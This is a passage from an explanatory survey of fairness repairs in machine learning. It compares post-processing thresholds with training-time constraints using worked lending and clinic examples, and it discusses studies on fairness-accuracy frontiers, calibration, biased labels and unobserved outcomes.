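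The lender could apply the equalized-odds repair of Hardt and colleagues to these decisions. Everyone in a group received the same decision, so the repair can only give them all the same chance of a loan, whether or not they would repay. Equalized odds then requires that chance to be the same in both groups. Half of all applicants would repay, so the repaired decisions are right 50% of the time, whatever that chance is.

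Approving everyone with savings is a much better fair rule. Its true positive rate is 80% in both groups (720 of 900 and 80 of 100), its false positive rate is 20% in both (20 of 100 and 180 of 900), and it makes the correct decision for 80% of applicants. A training method with an equalized-odds constraint could find this rule, but the repair cannot, because the decisions it starts from contain no information about anyone's savings.

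### What the output retains

The same repair succeeds if the lender has kept the probabilities in the last column of the table. With a threshold of 0.8 for group A and 0.2 for group B, it approves exactly the people with savings and restores the 80% accuracy. No rule that satisfies equalized odds can be more accurate, because these scores are Bayes-optimal. The result is harsh on some applicants, since the lender refuses people in group A with a 69% chance of repaying and approves people in group B with a 31% chance. But a training-time method would have to do the same, because these decisions follow from requiring equal error rates when the base rates are 90% and 10%.

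So the success of a repair depends on what the output retains. Turning both 0.97 and 0.69 into "yes" discarded the information about savings, and no later adjustment can restore it. What the output retains also depends on the loss that training minimizes. The output that minimizes squared error is the probability itself. Woodworth and colleagues show that this isn't true of the hinge loss, which support vector machines (an older type of classifier) use. In their example, the output that minimizes the hinge loss is again just the applicant's group.

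In their second example, repair fails even with squared error. The model must be a linear formula with a single input. The best single input is the group, so the model gives everyone in group A a score of 0.9 and everyone in group B a score of 0.1, for an average squared error of 0.09. These scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, so a calibration check would find nothing wrong. But they don't distinguish between people in the same group, so the repair can only replace them all with 0.5, which raises the error to 0.25. A formula that used savings instead would satisfy equalized odds with an error of 0.16. A similar problem arises if the formula may use both inputs but the total size of its weights has a tight cap, a common precaution against fitting noise. Keeping the scores doesn't help in these cases, so the lender would need either a less restricted model or a fairness constraint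 during training.

Woodworth and colleagues conclude that, in general, fairness has to be built into training. Their own procedure still uses both approaches, with half of the data used to train a classifier with approximately equal error rates and the other half used to remove the remaining gap by post-processing. They prove that post-processing lowers accuracy by no more than the size of that gap, so closing a gap of 3 percentage points lowers accuracy by at most 3 points. They also prove that finding the best fair yes/no classifier is computationally hard, so training-time methods usually only approximate it.

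### Eleven thousand models

Real data may rarely look like these examples. In 2023 Cruz and Hardt tested this by training 11,000 models on six data sets. Five came from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, and each covered 0.6 to 2.3 million people. Their tasks were to predict income, employment, commuting time, public health insurance and whether someone had moved house. The sixth was a medical survey of 49,075 people. The groups were racial in all six.

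Cruz and Hardt compared 20 methods. Four were ordinary models, namely gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 combined these with five fairness methods. Two of the five change the data before training, for instance by removing correlations between race and the other features. The other three are applied during training. One of these, exponentiated gradient, retrains a model many times with different weights on the cases and mixes the results. For each task, Cruz and Hardt trained 50 versions of every method with randomly chosen settings, to give each a good chance of reaching its best performance.

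They argued that two mistakes had distorted earlier comparisons. Researchers often compared a repair that closed the gap completely with a training-time method that left part of it open, and the two methods often started from models of different quality. In a made-up example, an ordinary model is 85% accurate with a gap of 20 points, and closing the gap completely lowers its accuracy to 80%. A model trained to be fair is 82% accurate with a gap of 5 points. The training-time method seems 2 points more accurate than the repair, but it only had to narrow the gap, and its model's scores might also be better.

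To separate these effects, Cruz and Hardt introduced a step they call unprocessing. It takes the scores of the model trained to be fair and chooses the group thresholds that maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. If the model in the example reaches 84% accuracy with these thresholds, its scores are slightly worse than the ordinary model's. The researcher can then repair the ordinary model until its gap is 5 points, the same as the fair model's original gap, and check whether its accuracy reaches 82%.

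For each task, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate one. They repaired this model to meet each permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on new cases. In all 11 sets of tests, the repaired model matched or beat every other model at every gap, within the margin of error. Finding the thresholds usually took seconds, while exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary boosting model.

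The most accurate model always used gradient boosting, and on three of the five census tasks it had also been trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt then undid that method's effect on the model's decisions. They suggest that the extra computing time may have improved the model's scores, and they cite research in which fairness constraints helped models learn from noisy labels. A developer who can retrain therefore has a reason to try fairness methods, judge them by how accurate the resulting scores are, and then use thresholds to control the size of the gap between groups.

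Some of the 11 tests were easy to pass. Five of them included only the two largest racial groups. In four of those five, the best model had a gap below 10 points before repair, and in two the gap was below 1 point, which left almost nothing to fix. The medical survey results were so uncertain that matching a competing method means little. The strongest evidence comes from the five census tasks with four racial groups. On the income task, the gap between these groups was 38 points before repair.

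The finding is also limited to equalized odds on tables of personal data, where boosting probably produces scores close to Bayes-optimal. A lender that cannot legally consider race when making decisions may have to choose a training-time method even if it is less accurate, because such a method may need race only during training.

### Why an earlier study found the opposite

Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) compared 18 variants of 13 fairness methods in *Through the Data Management Lens*. On average, post-processing was 2–5% less accurate than the alternatives. They used three small data sets, on incomes, reoffending (COMPAS) and credit risk. The table shows some of their results for methods that aim at equalized odds. The gaps, in percentage points, are between men and women for incomes and between black defendants and all others for reoffending.

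| Method | Incomes: accuracy | True positive gap | False positive gap | Reoffending: accuracy | True positive gap | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no repair | 84% | 9 | 8 | 68% | 14 | 25 |
| Repair of Hardt and colleagues | 78% | 10 | 7 | 62% | 9 | 7 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 81% | 4 | 1 | 66% | 1 | 3 |

Exponentiated gradient was more accurate than the repair and also left smaller gaps, so looser fairness targets cannot explain these results. A difference in the underlying models is harder to rule out. Every method applied before or after training used logistic regression, but the training-time methods learned their own models, and nobody unprocessed them. Still, this difference could probably explain the whole result only if those models produced better scores than the ordinary model, which was already the most accurate in the table.

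A more likely reason is that Islam and colleagues applied the repair to yes/no predictions, whereas Cruz and Hardt used the full scores. Working from yes/no predictions is a milder form of the problem the lender had with the savings data.

The repair also seems to have malfunctioned on the income data. It is meant to remove both gaps, but they were about as large afterwards as before. This is unlikely to be chance, because the data set covers tens of thousands of people. The reported precision and recall imply that, if error rates had been equal, women would have received positive predictions about two-thirds as often as men. The reported ratio is instead 0.97, close to demographic parity, which this repair is not designed to produce. Whatever the cause, the 78% is a poor guide to how equalized odds affects accuracy.

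For demographic parity, looser targets explain much of the difference in accuracy. On the income data, the older repair method that changes only decisions near the threshold reached 76% accuracy and a ratio of 0.95 between the two sexes' rates of positive predictions. Three of the six competing methods in the main comparison were more accurate, at 77% to 82%, but their ratios were only 0.74 to 0.80. A fourth matched the repair on both measures. Islam and colleagues separately tested two more methods that were more accurate than the repair at equal or similar ratios. One reached 79% with a ratio of 0.95, and the other 80% with a ratio of 0.90. The repair therefore still had some disadvantage, but a smaller one than the averages suggest.

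Post-processing was more robust than most other methods to some errors in the training data. Islam and colleagues corrupted the records of half of the black defendants and a tenth of the others in the reoffending data. Swapping or distorting features such as age and prior convictions hardly affected the fairness of the repaired models, while most other methods lost 5–10% of their accuracy and often missed their fairness targets. Post-processing also performed worse when the errors were in race and reoffending, because it depends on that information.

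### Corrections that use a person's features

Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash proved in *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning* (2021) that pre-processing outperforms post-processing under mild conditions. Their pre-processing changes each person's features just before they enter a finished classifier, and doesn't change the training data. If the classifier always approves one loan application and always refuses another, the pre-processor can force either decision by substituting one of these for a person's real application. It can therefore do everything a post-processor can, and it can do more because it uses all of the person's features, while the post-processor in the theorem has only the yes/no prediction and the person's group. Neither method retrains the model, so the advantage comes from this extra information.

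A correction at the output stage can use the features as well. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, add a small adjustment T, calculated from a person's features x, to the original score:

corrected score = original score + T(x)

Many training-time methods minimize the prediction error plus a penalty for unfairness. FRAPPÉ keeps the penalty but replaces the prediction error with the distance between the corrected and original scores. It fits the correction T to minimize this sum and leaves the original model unchanged.

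For some models, this gives exactly the same result as training with the penalty from the start. In linear regression, let f₀ be the ordinary best fit and f any other linear model with the same features. Then

average of (y − f)² = average of (y − f₀)² + average of (f₀ − f)²

because the errors of the best fit are uncorrelated with the features. The first term on the right does not depend on f. Minimizing the error of f plus a penalty is therefore the same as minimizing its distance from f₀ plus that penalty. Ţifrea and colleagues prove the equivalence for generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression.

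They have no such proof for neural networks, but in their experiments the corrected networks had about the same trade-offs between error and fairness as networks trained with the penalty. A linear formula was enough for the correction. With the correction, producing a full range of trade-offs on the income data took 12 minutes instead of 85 for one penalty, and 15 instead of 113 for another. The correction also worked much better than training with the penalty when few training cases had group labels. In that setting, the networks trained with the penalty overfitted it and did barely better than randomly switching some predictions to the favourable outcome.

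FRAPPÉ does not require a new person's group, and it can handle attributes such as age without dividing people into bands. It requires the person's other features, so someone who has only a vendor's scores cannot use it. On the income data, its corrections were strongly correlated with marital status, even among people of the same sex. A bank might find it hard to defend a fairness adjustment that depends on whether someone is married.

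On four data sets, FRAPPÉ cut the average gap in error rates by 32–53% compared with a leading post-processing method that adjusts scores by group, while adding no more than 2% to the prediction error. This is compatible with the results of Cruz and Hardt, who repaired the best of 1,000 models, mostly on much larger data sets. If a score already captures nearly all the information the features contain about the outcome, using the features again in the correction can improve it only slightly.

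### Images and text

Cruz and Hardt left images and text for later research, and there is less evidence on them. In the ensemble experiments, group thresholds worked well on the large collection of face photographs but poorly on the small medical data sets.

Other repairs work inside the network. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes two for detectors of faked images that have already been trained. Fair-FLIP reweights the inputs to the network's last layer to reduce the influence of features that vary a lot between groups. BPFA suppresses activations (the signals inside the network) that contribute to biased results. Both can use more information than the final score contains, but a customer who receives only scores cannot apply them.

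For text, *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) directly compared threshold adjustment with two training-time methods, using a small language model and 200,000 comments to test the detection of toxic comments on news sites. Such models often learn to treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. One training-time method gave more weight to comments from rare combinations of group and label. The other, Group DRO, kept shifting weight during training toward whichever group had the highest loss. The table shows how many percentage points higher the error rate was for comments that mentioned a group than for those that didn't.

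| Comments mentioning | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO | Ordinary training, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 19.9 | 21.7 | 20.5 | 19.7 |
| Muslims | 9.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 11.2 |
| Christians | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Women | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Men | 5.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 4.7 |

Neither adjusting thresholds after training nor building fairness into training closed the largest gap. Surana attributes this to harmless comments with extremely high toxicity scores, which no threshold can separate from toxic ones. That explanation fits the training-time methods better than the ordinarily trained model whose thresholds Surana adjusted. After reweighting, 10.4% of the harmless comments mentioning white people scored above 0.9, compared with 0.5% after ordinary training.

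A better explanation is that the scores ranked comments poorly within the group. A randomly chosen toxic comment outscored a randomly chosen harmless one 94% of the time overall, but only 76% of the time among comments mentioning white people. Neither training-time method improved the ranking within groups. Surana also chose the thresholds to equalize total error rates rather than to meet equalized odds, and no threshold can push a group's total error below the minimum that its scores allow. The samples were also small. Only 276 test comments mentioned white people, so the error rate for that group is uncertain by about 5 percentage points in either direction.

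The training-time methods also made the scores less reliable. After ordinary training, the average mismatch between scores and actual toxicity was 7.7 points larger for comments mentioning white people than for comments mentioning no group. Reweighting increased this difference to 23.2 points. Group DRO nearly removed it, but only by making the scores unreliable for all comments.

This matters for repairs that depend on how certain a score is. For example, a website could let human moderators decide the fifth of comments with the least certain scores. With the ordinary model, setting those comments aside reduced the gap for comments about Muslims from 9.3 points to 0.8, and for comments about white people from 19.9 to 13.5. With Group DRO, setting aside the least certain comments raised the error rate among the rest.

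## How much of the accuracy lost to a fairness constraint can be recovered?

In the toxicity experiments, neither group thresholds nor training-time methods closed the largest gap. When every method gets about the same result, the methods may all be poor, or the data may not allow a better one. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) developed a way to distinguish these two cases in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*.

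### Two parts of the loss

In a hypothetical task, the best possible model is 85% accurate without a fairness constraint and 82% accurate when the gap between groups can be at most 5 points. A company's model stays within the same 5 points and is 79% accurate, 6 points below the unconstrained best.

Three of those points are the gap between the best unconstrained accuracy and the fairness-accuracy frontier, and no model can recover them on the same data. The other three are the gap between the frontier and the company's model, and a better model could recover them. Wang and colleagues call the unrecoverable part aleatoric discrimination, because it comes from the data, and the recoverable part epistemic discrimination, because it comes from choices made while building the model.

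The company can't tell from its own results how much of the lost accuracy is recoverable and how much is unavoidable. If its model was 83% accurate before the repair, it sees a 4-point loss, which equals neither amount. To know whether a better method is worth looking for, it needs an estimate of the frontier, the highest accuracy possible at each level of fairness.

### Estimating the frontier

The frontier is a constrained maximum:

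frontier(α) = max over all classifiers h of P(h(X) = Y), subject to gap(h) ≤ α

X stands for the features, Y for the actual outcome and α for the permitted gap. When α is 1, the constraint excludes no classifier, so the frontier is the accuracy of the best unconstrained classifier. The frontier depends on which features are in X, including whether the person's group is one of them, but not on the type of model.

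Each further point by which the fairness gap is narrowed lowers the best achievable accuracy by at least as much as the point before, because two classifiers can always be mixed at random. Suppose the best accuracy is 85% at a gap of 15 points and 82% at a gap of 5. Picking one of the two models for each person with equal probability gives 83.5% accuracy and a gap of at most 10 points, so the best accuracy at a 10-point gap is at least 83.5%. Narrowing the gap from 15 points to 10 therefore loses at most 1.5 points of accuracy, while narrowing it from 10 to 5 loses at least 1.5.

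With two groups and yes/no decisions, accuracy and the usual fairness gaps depend on only four numbers, the true and false positive rates in each group. A search can therefore cover those rates instead of every possible classifier, which would be impossible. But it is hard to know which combinations of rates are attainable. When Wang and colleagues did not restrict the search to attainable combinations, it returned near-perfect prediction for both groups, and the estimated frontier was close to 100% accuracy at every permitted gap.

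They took the missing limit from results that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. A classifier turns features into a decision, perhaps with some randomness, so the decision cannot contain more information about a person's group and outcome than the features do. Blackwell's results turn this into inequalities that all attainable rates must satisfy. Because there are infinitely many inequalities, the procedure adds them one at a time. It finds the most accurate rates that meet the fairness constraint and the inequalities added so far, adds the inequality those rates violate most, and repeats.

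Wang and colleagues ran 20 rounds of this procedure. Some inequalities are always missing from the list, so the estimated frontier can be too high but, apart from sampling error, not too low. The true frontier must also be at least as high as the best existing fair model. Where these upper and lower limits nearly meet, they confine the frontier to a narrow range.

### How close existing methods come

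Wang and colleagues estimated the frontier for four data sets, covering incomes, reoffending (COMPAS), German credit applicants and the mathematics results of American high-school students. They compared it with exponentiated gradient, which is applied during training, and with four post-processing methods, including those of Hardt and Pleiss. The best methods came close to the estimated frontier on all four data sets. On incomes and reoffending, the best were exponentiated gradient and FairProjection, a post-processing method.

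Wang and colleagues conclude that inventing more methods for such data brings diminishing returns. A 2022 survey they cite had already counted nearly 400.

But their experiment leaves out one source of recoverable loss. They trained the models on an entire data set and tested them on cases drawn from the same set, to keep sampling error out of the comparison. A real lender's model has to score new applicants, and it loses accuracy wherever it has fitted quirks of the old ones. The German data covers only 1,000 people, so that loss could be considerable in practice. The experiment therefore shows that good methods get close to the frontier when data is plentiful.

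Wang and colleagues found worse results when one group had more missing values. They erased each feature with a probability of 10% for men in the income data and white defendants in the reoffending data, and with a probability of 10%, then 50%, then 70% for women and black defendants. The income model had six features, so at the highest setting a woman's record kept 1.8 of them on average and a man's kept 5.4. The estimated frontier fell as more of the disadvantaged group's data was erased, and so did the accuracy of exponentiated gradient at a given gap. The method could still narrow the gap, but only with a large loss of overall accuracy, because the constraint also lowers accuracy for the group that is easier to predict.

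A better fairness algorithm cannot recover this loss, but handling missing values differently might recover some of it. Wang and colleagues replaced every missing value with the most common value of that feature, so no model can tell a real entry from a filled-in one. A model that treats "missing" as a separate category has at least as much information, so its frontier is at least as high. Some of the loss they count as unrecoverable may therefore come from how they filled in the missing values.

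### What calibration contributes

Calibration uses the same features as the original model, so it can't recover accuracy that would require new information. How much it does recover depends on how the repair uses the scores. If a lender picks each group's threshold by checking recorded outcomes, calibrating a group's scores beforehand by stretching or shifting them makes no difference. But some newer methods use no outcomes at the repair stage. They treat the scores as true probabilities and use them to calculate how many mistakes each threshold would produce, so the calculations are wrong if the scores are miscalibrated.

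Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, worked out how good the scores have to be, including when groups overlap. Ten overlapping groups can divide people into as many as 1,024 combinations, and setting a separate threshold for each would require data on each. Globus-Harris and colleagues show that the best rule needs only ten numbers, one per group. If the aim is to equalize false positive rates and both kinds of mistake count equally, the threshold for a person is normally

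t = (1 + s) / (2 + s), where s = Σ λ(g) · (m(g) − β(g)), summed over all groups g

Here m(g) is 1 if the person belongs to group g and 0 otherwise, β(g) is the share of all actual negatives who belong to g, and λ(g) is the number to be chosen. If every λ is 0, the threshold is 0.5 for everyone. Suppose half of the actual negatives are women and a fifth are over 60, and that λ is 0.4 for women and 0.5 for people over 60. The threshold is then 0.62 for a woman over 60, 0.55 for a man over 60, 0.52 for a younger woman and 0.41 for a younger man.

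The scores don't have to be Bayes-optimal for this to work well. It is enough that they are multicalibrated for the groups, for the people whom any competing model would approve, for the overlaps between the two, and for the sets of people that such thresholds pick out. If ε is the largest remaining calibration error on any of these sets, then

error rate ≤ error rate of the best fair competing model + 5ε + 4√ε

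The guarantee compares the result only with models in a class chosen in advance, such as all small decision trees, and not with the frontier itself. To keep the extra error below one percentage point, ε has to be about 0.000006. With ε at 0.01, the bound allows 45 points of extra error and is useless. The constraint also gives small groups little protection, because it multiplies the gap between a group's false positive rate and the overall rate by the share of the population who are in that group and actually negative. If that share is 2% and the limit is 0.01, the two rates may differ by 50 points.

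In an experiment with Pennsylvania census data, Globus-Harris and colleagues grouped people by sex and by race and set the limit on fairness violations at 0.01. The repaired model had an error rate of 19.9%, and its largest violation was 0.0098. They used ordinary boosted trees and did not multicalibrate the scores, so the experiment supports the repair procedure but doesn't test the guarantee.

Xian and Zhao compared calibrated with uncalibrated inputs when repairing models that predicted income, reoffending or occupation (from short biographies). The repair had no access to people's group membership, so it relied on estimated probabilities for each combination of group and outcome. Calibrating these estimates first, with Platt scaling on the small data sets and isotonic regression on the large ones, often led to smaller gaps, higher accuracy or both. Calibration is therefore worth trying,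 but it did not improve results consistently across data sets, models or fairness criteria.

### What mixing models contributes

Averaging several good models can recover some of the loss by improving the scores, which is how repaired deep ensembles came to be more accurate than unrepaired single networks. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* mixes models for another reason. It leaves a finished model as it is and dilutes its predictions with those of a deliberately simple one:

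combined prediction = w · original + (1 − w) · simple

In the experiments, the simple model used a single feature, chosen because predictions based on it alone did well on the fairness measures. For incomes this was years of education, and for reoffending it was the seriousness of the charge. The weight w is either the same for everyone or a function of the person's features. An optimizer chooses the weights, and in one version also fits the simple model, to minimize

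distance between combined and original predictions + c · gap between groups

A larger c puts more emphasis on fairness. The method doesn't require knowing a new person's group. But when w depends on features, the weights differ noticeably between groups, so those features probably act partly as a stand-in for group membership.

The table shows the most accurate and the fairest versions for several classification tasks. The gaps are the differences, in percentage points, between the rates of positive predictions for men and women.

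| Task and original model | Most accurate version: accuracy | Gap | Fairest version: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, random forest | 84.8% | 17.7 | 76.4% | 0.2 |
| Reoffending, random forest | 63.0% | 11.6 | 50.3% | 0.1 |
| Credit, neural network | 72.5% | 3.0 | 70.5% | 0.0 |
| Heart disease, neural network | 91.4% | 0.9 | 91.3% | 0.0 |

These results are less impressive than the small gaps suggest. As Xian and Zhao point out, a classifier that gives everyone the same answer always satisfies constraints of this kind. In the heart data, only 8.6% of people have heart disease, so predicting that nobody has it would be right about 91.4% of the time. In the income data, about three-quarters of people earn $50,000 or less, so predicting a low income for everyone would do about as well as the fairest version. In the reoffending data, the fairest version is no more accurate than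 random guessing between the two outcomes.

Much of this loss was recoverable. One version of the mixture had an accuracy of about 76% on the income data, with a gap of 1.0 points. In the same comparison, exponentiated gradient reached 84.0% accuracy with a gap of 1.2 points. However, it targeted only demographic parity and left large differences in error rates.

The regression task was to predict the insurance charges of 1,338 people. With one fixed weight for everyone, the mixture cut the gap between men's and women's predictions by 23%, from 0.0360 to 0.0278, but its mean squared error rose to as much as 0.0150. That is more than double the error of FRAPPÉ, which was 0.0067 with a gap of 0.0359.

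The results for survival analysis look better. The main accuracy measure there is the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of people whom the model puts in the right order. Among 481 heart-attack patients, the gap in predicted survival fell from 0.048 to below 0.04 while the C-index stayed at about 0.77. Another version reduced the gap to 0.018 with a C-index between 0.74 and 0.76. For 1,129 employees, where the event was leaving the job, the gap fell from 0.014 to below 0.01 and the C-index stayed at about 0.66. A fifth of each data set was held out for testing, so these figures come from about 96 patients and 226 employees, too few to establish differences this small.

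### When fairness costs no accuracy

A constraint costs nothing if the most accurate decisions already satisfy it. This was nearly the case in two of Cruz and Hardt's tests.

A repair can still lose accuracy in this situation if it has to guess people's groups. Xian and Zhao constructed cases in which the best unconstrained classifier was already fair but looked unfair according to faulty group estimates. The repair then corrected a gap that did not exist. They proved that errors in the group estimates raise the error rate by at most

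2ε / (α + ε)

where ε measures how far the estimates are off and α is the permitted gap. The bound reflects a crude way of satisfying the constraint, which is to ignore the features of a random share of people and give them all the same decision. If ε is 0.01, the bound is 18 percentage points for a permitted gap of 10 points, and 67 for a permitted gap of 2. These are worst cases, but Xian and Zhao found examples that come within a constant factor of them. All of this loss is recoverable with better information about groups.

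A fairness constraint also need not reduce accuracy when many different decisions are equally accurate. The hypothetical lender with three scores makes the right decision for 69% of applicants, however many of those scored 0.5 it approves. It could approve everyone scored 0.9 and, among those scored 0.5, all 600 in group B and 432 of the 450 in group A. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 64%, which satisfies equalized odds exactly with no loss of accuracy. But the lender's profit of 1,200 units would become a loss of 864, because a default costs it more than a repaid loan earns.

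### Moving the frontier with new features

A new feature can move the frontier, which calibration and averaging cannot do. Suppose the lender uses rent payment records and finds that, of the 600 applicants in group B who scored 0.5, 150 have a 0.9 probability of repaying, 150 have a 0.1 probability, and 300 stay at 0.5. With the same threshold of 0.7, the lender now approves 350 people in group B instead of 200, and 315 of them repay. Group B's true positive rate rises from 36% to 63%, compared with 60% in group A, and the lender's profit rises from 1,200 units to 1,500.

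Xian and Zhao's models were generally more accurate when given each person's group as a feature, though the gaps between groups were larger before repair.

Adding more cases with the same features does not change the best accuracy a model can reach under a fairness constraint. Wang and colleagues therefore advise collecting the missing information when one group's records are incomplete.

New features can also widen the gap between the groups' true positive rates. If only group A had rent records, and they split its applicants scored 0.5 in the same way, moving 150 up and 150 down, group A's true positive rate would rise to 82.5% while group B's stayed at 36%. The frontier would be no lower than before, because the lender could ignore the records, but the lender's most profitable policy would be much less equal.

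## Can a repair of the outputs correct for biased labels and unrepresentative data?

New features can move the fairness-accuracy frontier, but estimating the frontier requires recorded outcomes, which may be wrong or missing. Doctors may never have diagnosed a sick patient, and a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If such omissions are more common in one group, a repair based on the records may correct the wrong thing.

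### A gap that exists only in the records

A hypothetical clinic uses a model to select patients for extra help. Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 400 of whom need help. In each group, the model selects 320 of the 400 who need help and 60 of the 600 who don't. Its true positive rate is therefore 80% and its false positive rate 10% in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds.

The clinic's records are complete for group A, but in group B they miss a random 30% of the people who need help.

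| Group B | Patients | Selected by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Need help, recorded | 280 | 224 |
| Need help, not recorded | 120 | 96 |
| Don't need help | 600 | 60 |

An auditor who trusts the records counts the 120 people in the second row as not needing help. The auditor still gets the correct true positive rate for group B, 224 of 280, or 80%. But the group's false positive rate appears to be 156 of 720, or about 22%, compared with 10% in group A.

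An auditor who wants equal opportunity correctly finds nothing to repair. For an auditor who wants equalized odds, the groups' false positive rates appear to differ by 12 points. If the auditor has only the yes/no decisions and treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, the procedure of Hardt and colleagues leaves group B's decisions alone and makes group A's worse to match. It withdraws help from about 3% of the selected patients in group A and gives it to 13% of the others, choosing at random. The number of people in group A who get help they don't need rises from 60 to 130. The actual false positive rates are now 22% in group A and 10% in group B, so the repair has created a real gap as large as the apparent one it closed.

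Calibration would also do harm. In group B, a patient with a 60% chance of needing help has only a 42% chance of a recorded need. Calibrating to the records lowers her score from 0.6 to 0.42, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so she loses her place.

Even equal opportunity is reliable here only because the records miss people at random. People who rarely see a doctor have short medical files, so both the model and the auditor may miss their need. If the 120 people with unrecorded need included all 80 whom the model misses, the model would have selected everyone in group B with a recorded need. Its true positive rate for group B would appear to be 100%, and a repair might take help from group B to match group A's 80%.

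The auditor can't settle this by studying the records more closely, because the counts would be the same if the records were complete and only 280 people in group B needed help. In that case, the false positive rate really would be 22%. To distinguish the two situations, the auditor needs outside information, such as a medical examination of a random sample.

Demographic parity doesn't use outcomes, so errors in the labels cannot distort its measurement. The clinic's model satisfies it by selecting 380 people from each group. But demographic parity may still be the wrong constraint, even though it is easy to measure. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulated lender with biased labels. Constraints that depended on those labels failed to remove the unfairness. Demographic parity removed it, but only because the simulation shifted one group's labels in a particularly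 simple way.

Researchers can measure the error by starting with correct labels and corrupting them on purpose. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports such tests for models that outline objects in pictures, scored by how well the predicted outline overlaps with the labelled one. On celebrity photographs, raising corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the measured gap between groups from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0. At the same level of corruption, the measured gap was too large when the faulty labels made objects too big, and too small when they made objects too small.

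### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

A model can also predict its label accurately for every group and still be unfair, if the label is a poor measure of what matters. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial tool that American health systems use to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover about 200 million people a year.

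The tool uses insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much a patient's care will cost in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

The scores predicted cost about equally well for both races. At the median score, black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients' care $4,995. But the same scores understated black patients' illness relative to white patients'. At the cut-off for automatic entry, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with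 the same score.

The two findings are compatible because the health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including practical barriers to getting care, lower trust in doctors, and discrimination by doctors.

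They then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of black patients in the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This simulation amounts to setting a separate threshold for each race, so in principle a hospital could correct much of the disparity at the output stage. But it would need health records to choose the thresholds. With cost as the label, calibrating the scores by race would have changed almost nothing. Demographic parity would have made things worse, because Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but almost 18% of the automatic group, and equal selection rates would have cut their share by about a third. They were already more likely to be selected because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2.

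Obermeyer and colleagues also tested an upstream change by training new models in the same way to predict different outcomes, using two-thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of patients when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The patients selected by the second model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first, so a hospital that only wanted to find expensive patients would lose some accuracy. The share of black patients rose less than in the simulation, but the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, while the new model had to predict them from the previous year's claims.

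Changing the label worked without using race, so it may be easier to defend than separate thresholds. The new label is still imperfect because it depends on diagnoses. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year versus 4.9) despite being sicker, so doctors may have missed more of their illnesses.

Doctors' judgement did little to correct the tool. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random from people with similar scores. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%, so a second model with a better label could have improved decisions without replacing the original tool.

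### Outcomes that nobody observed

Past decisions can leave people out of the records altogether. Suppose two groups each contain 500 people who would repay a loan, but a lender's old loan officers were stricter with group B. In group A, the officers approved all 500, and a threshold of 0.6 on the lender's new score would pass 400 of them. In group B, they approved only applicants who would now score above 0.7, including 250 of the 500 who would repay.

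The lender wants a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. A threshold of 0.75 passes 200 of the 250 group-B repayers in its records, so the repair looks successful. But group B has another 250 people who would repay and are not recorded as repayers, and they all score below the threshold. The real true positive rate in group B is 200 of 500, or 40%, half that of group A.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, worked out when this happens. For group g and threshold t, let Δ(g, t) be the true positive rate among everyone minus the rate among people in the records. If a repair makes the recorded rates equal, the gap that remains is

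gap = Δ(A, t for group A) − Δ(B, t for group B)

In the example, Δ is 0 for group A and 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 for group B, so the remaining gap is 40 percentage points. If the records distorted both rates by the same amount, the repair would work.

The clearest case is when past lenders accepted risky applicants from group A but only the safest from group B. Among people who would repay, scores for group A then run lower in the records than in the group as a whole, while scores for group B run higher. Kallus and Zhou prove that no threshold adjustment based on such records can leave group B better off than group A, and that at least one leaves it worse off.

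A sensible lender will usually have picked the safer applicants in both groups, which pushes up the recorded scores in both. Group B still loses if the distortion is greater for B throughout the range containing both thresholds. Kallus and Zhou simulated 100,000 loan applicants with this pattern and gave the lender the Bayes-optimal score, the best possible without using the group. Every repair that set the recorded true positive rate between 58% and 95% left the disadvantaged group worse off. So even a Bayes-optimal score doesn't guarantee a fair result if the lender chooses its thresholds on a skewed sample.

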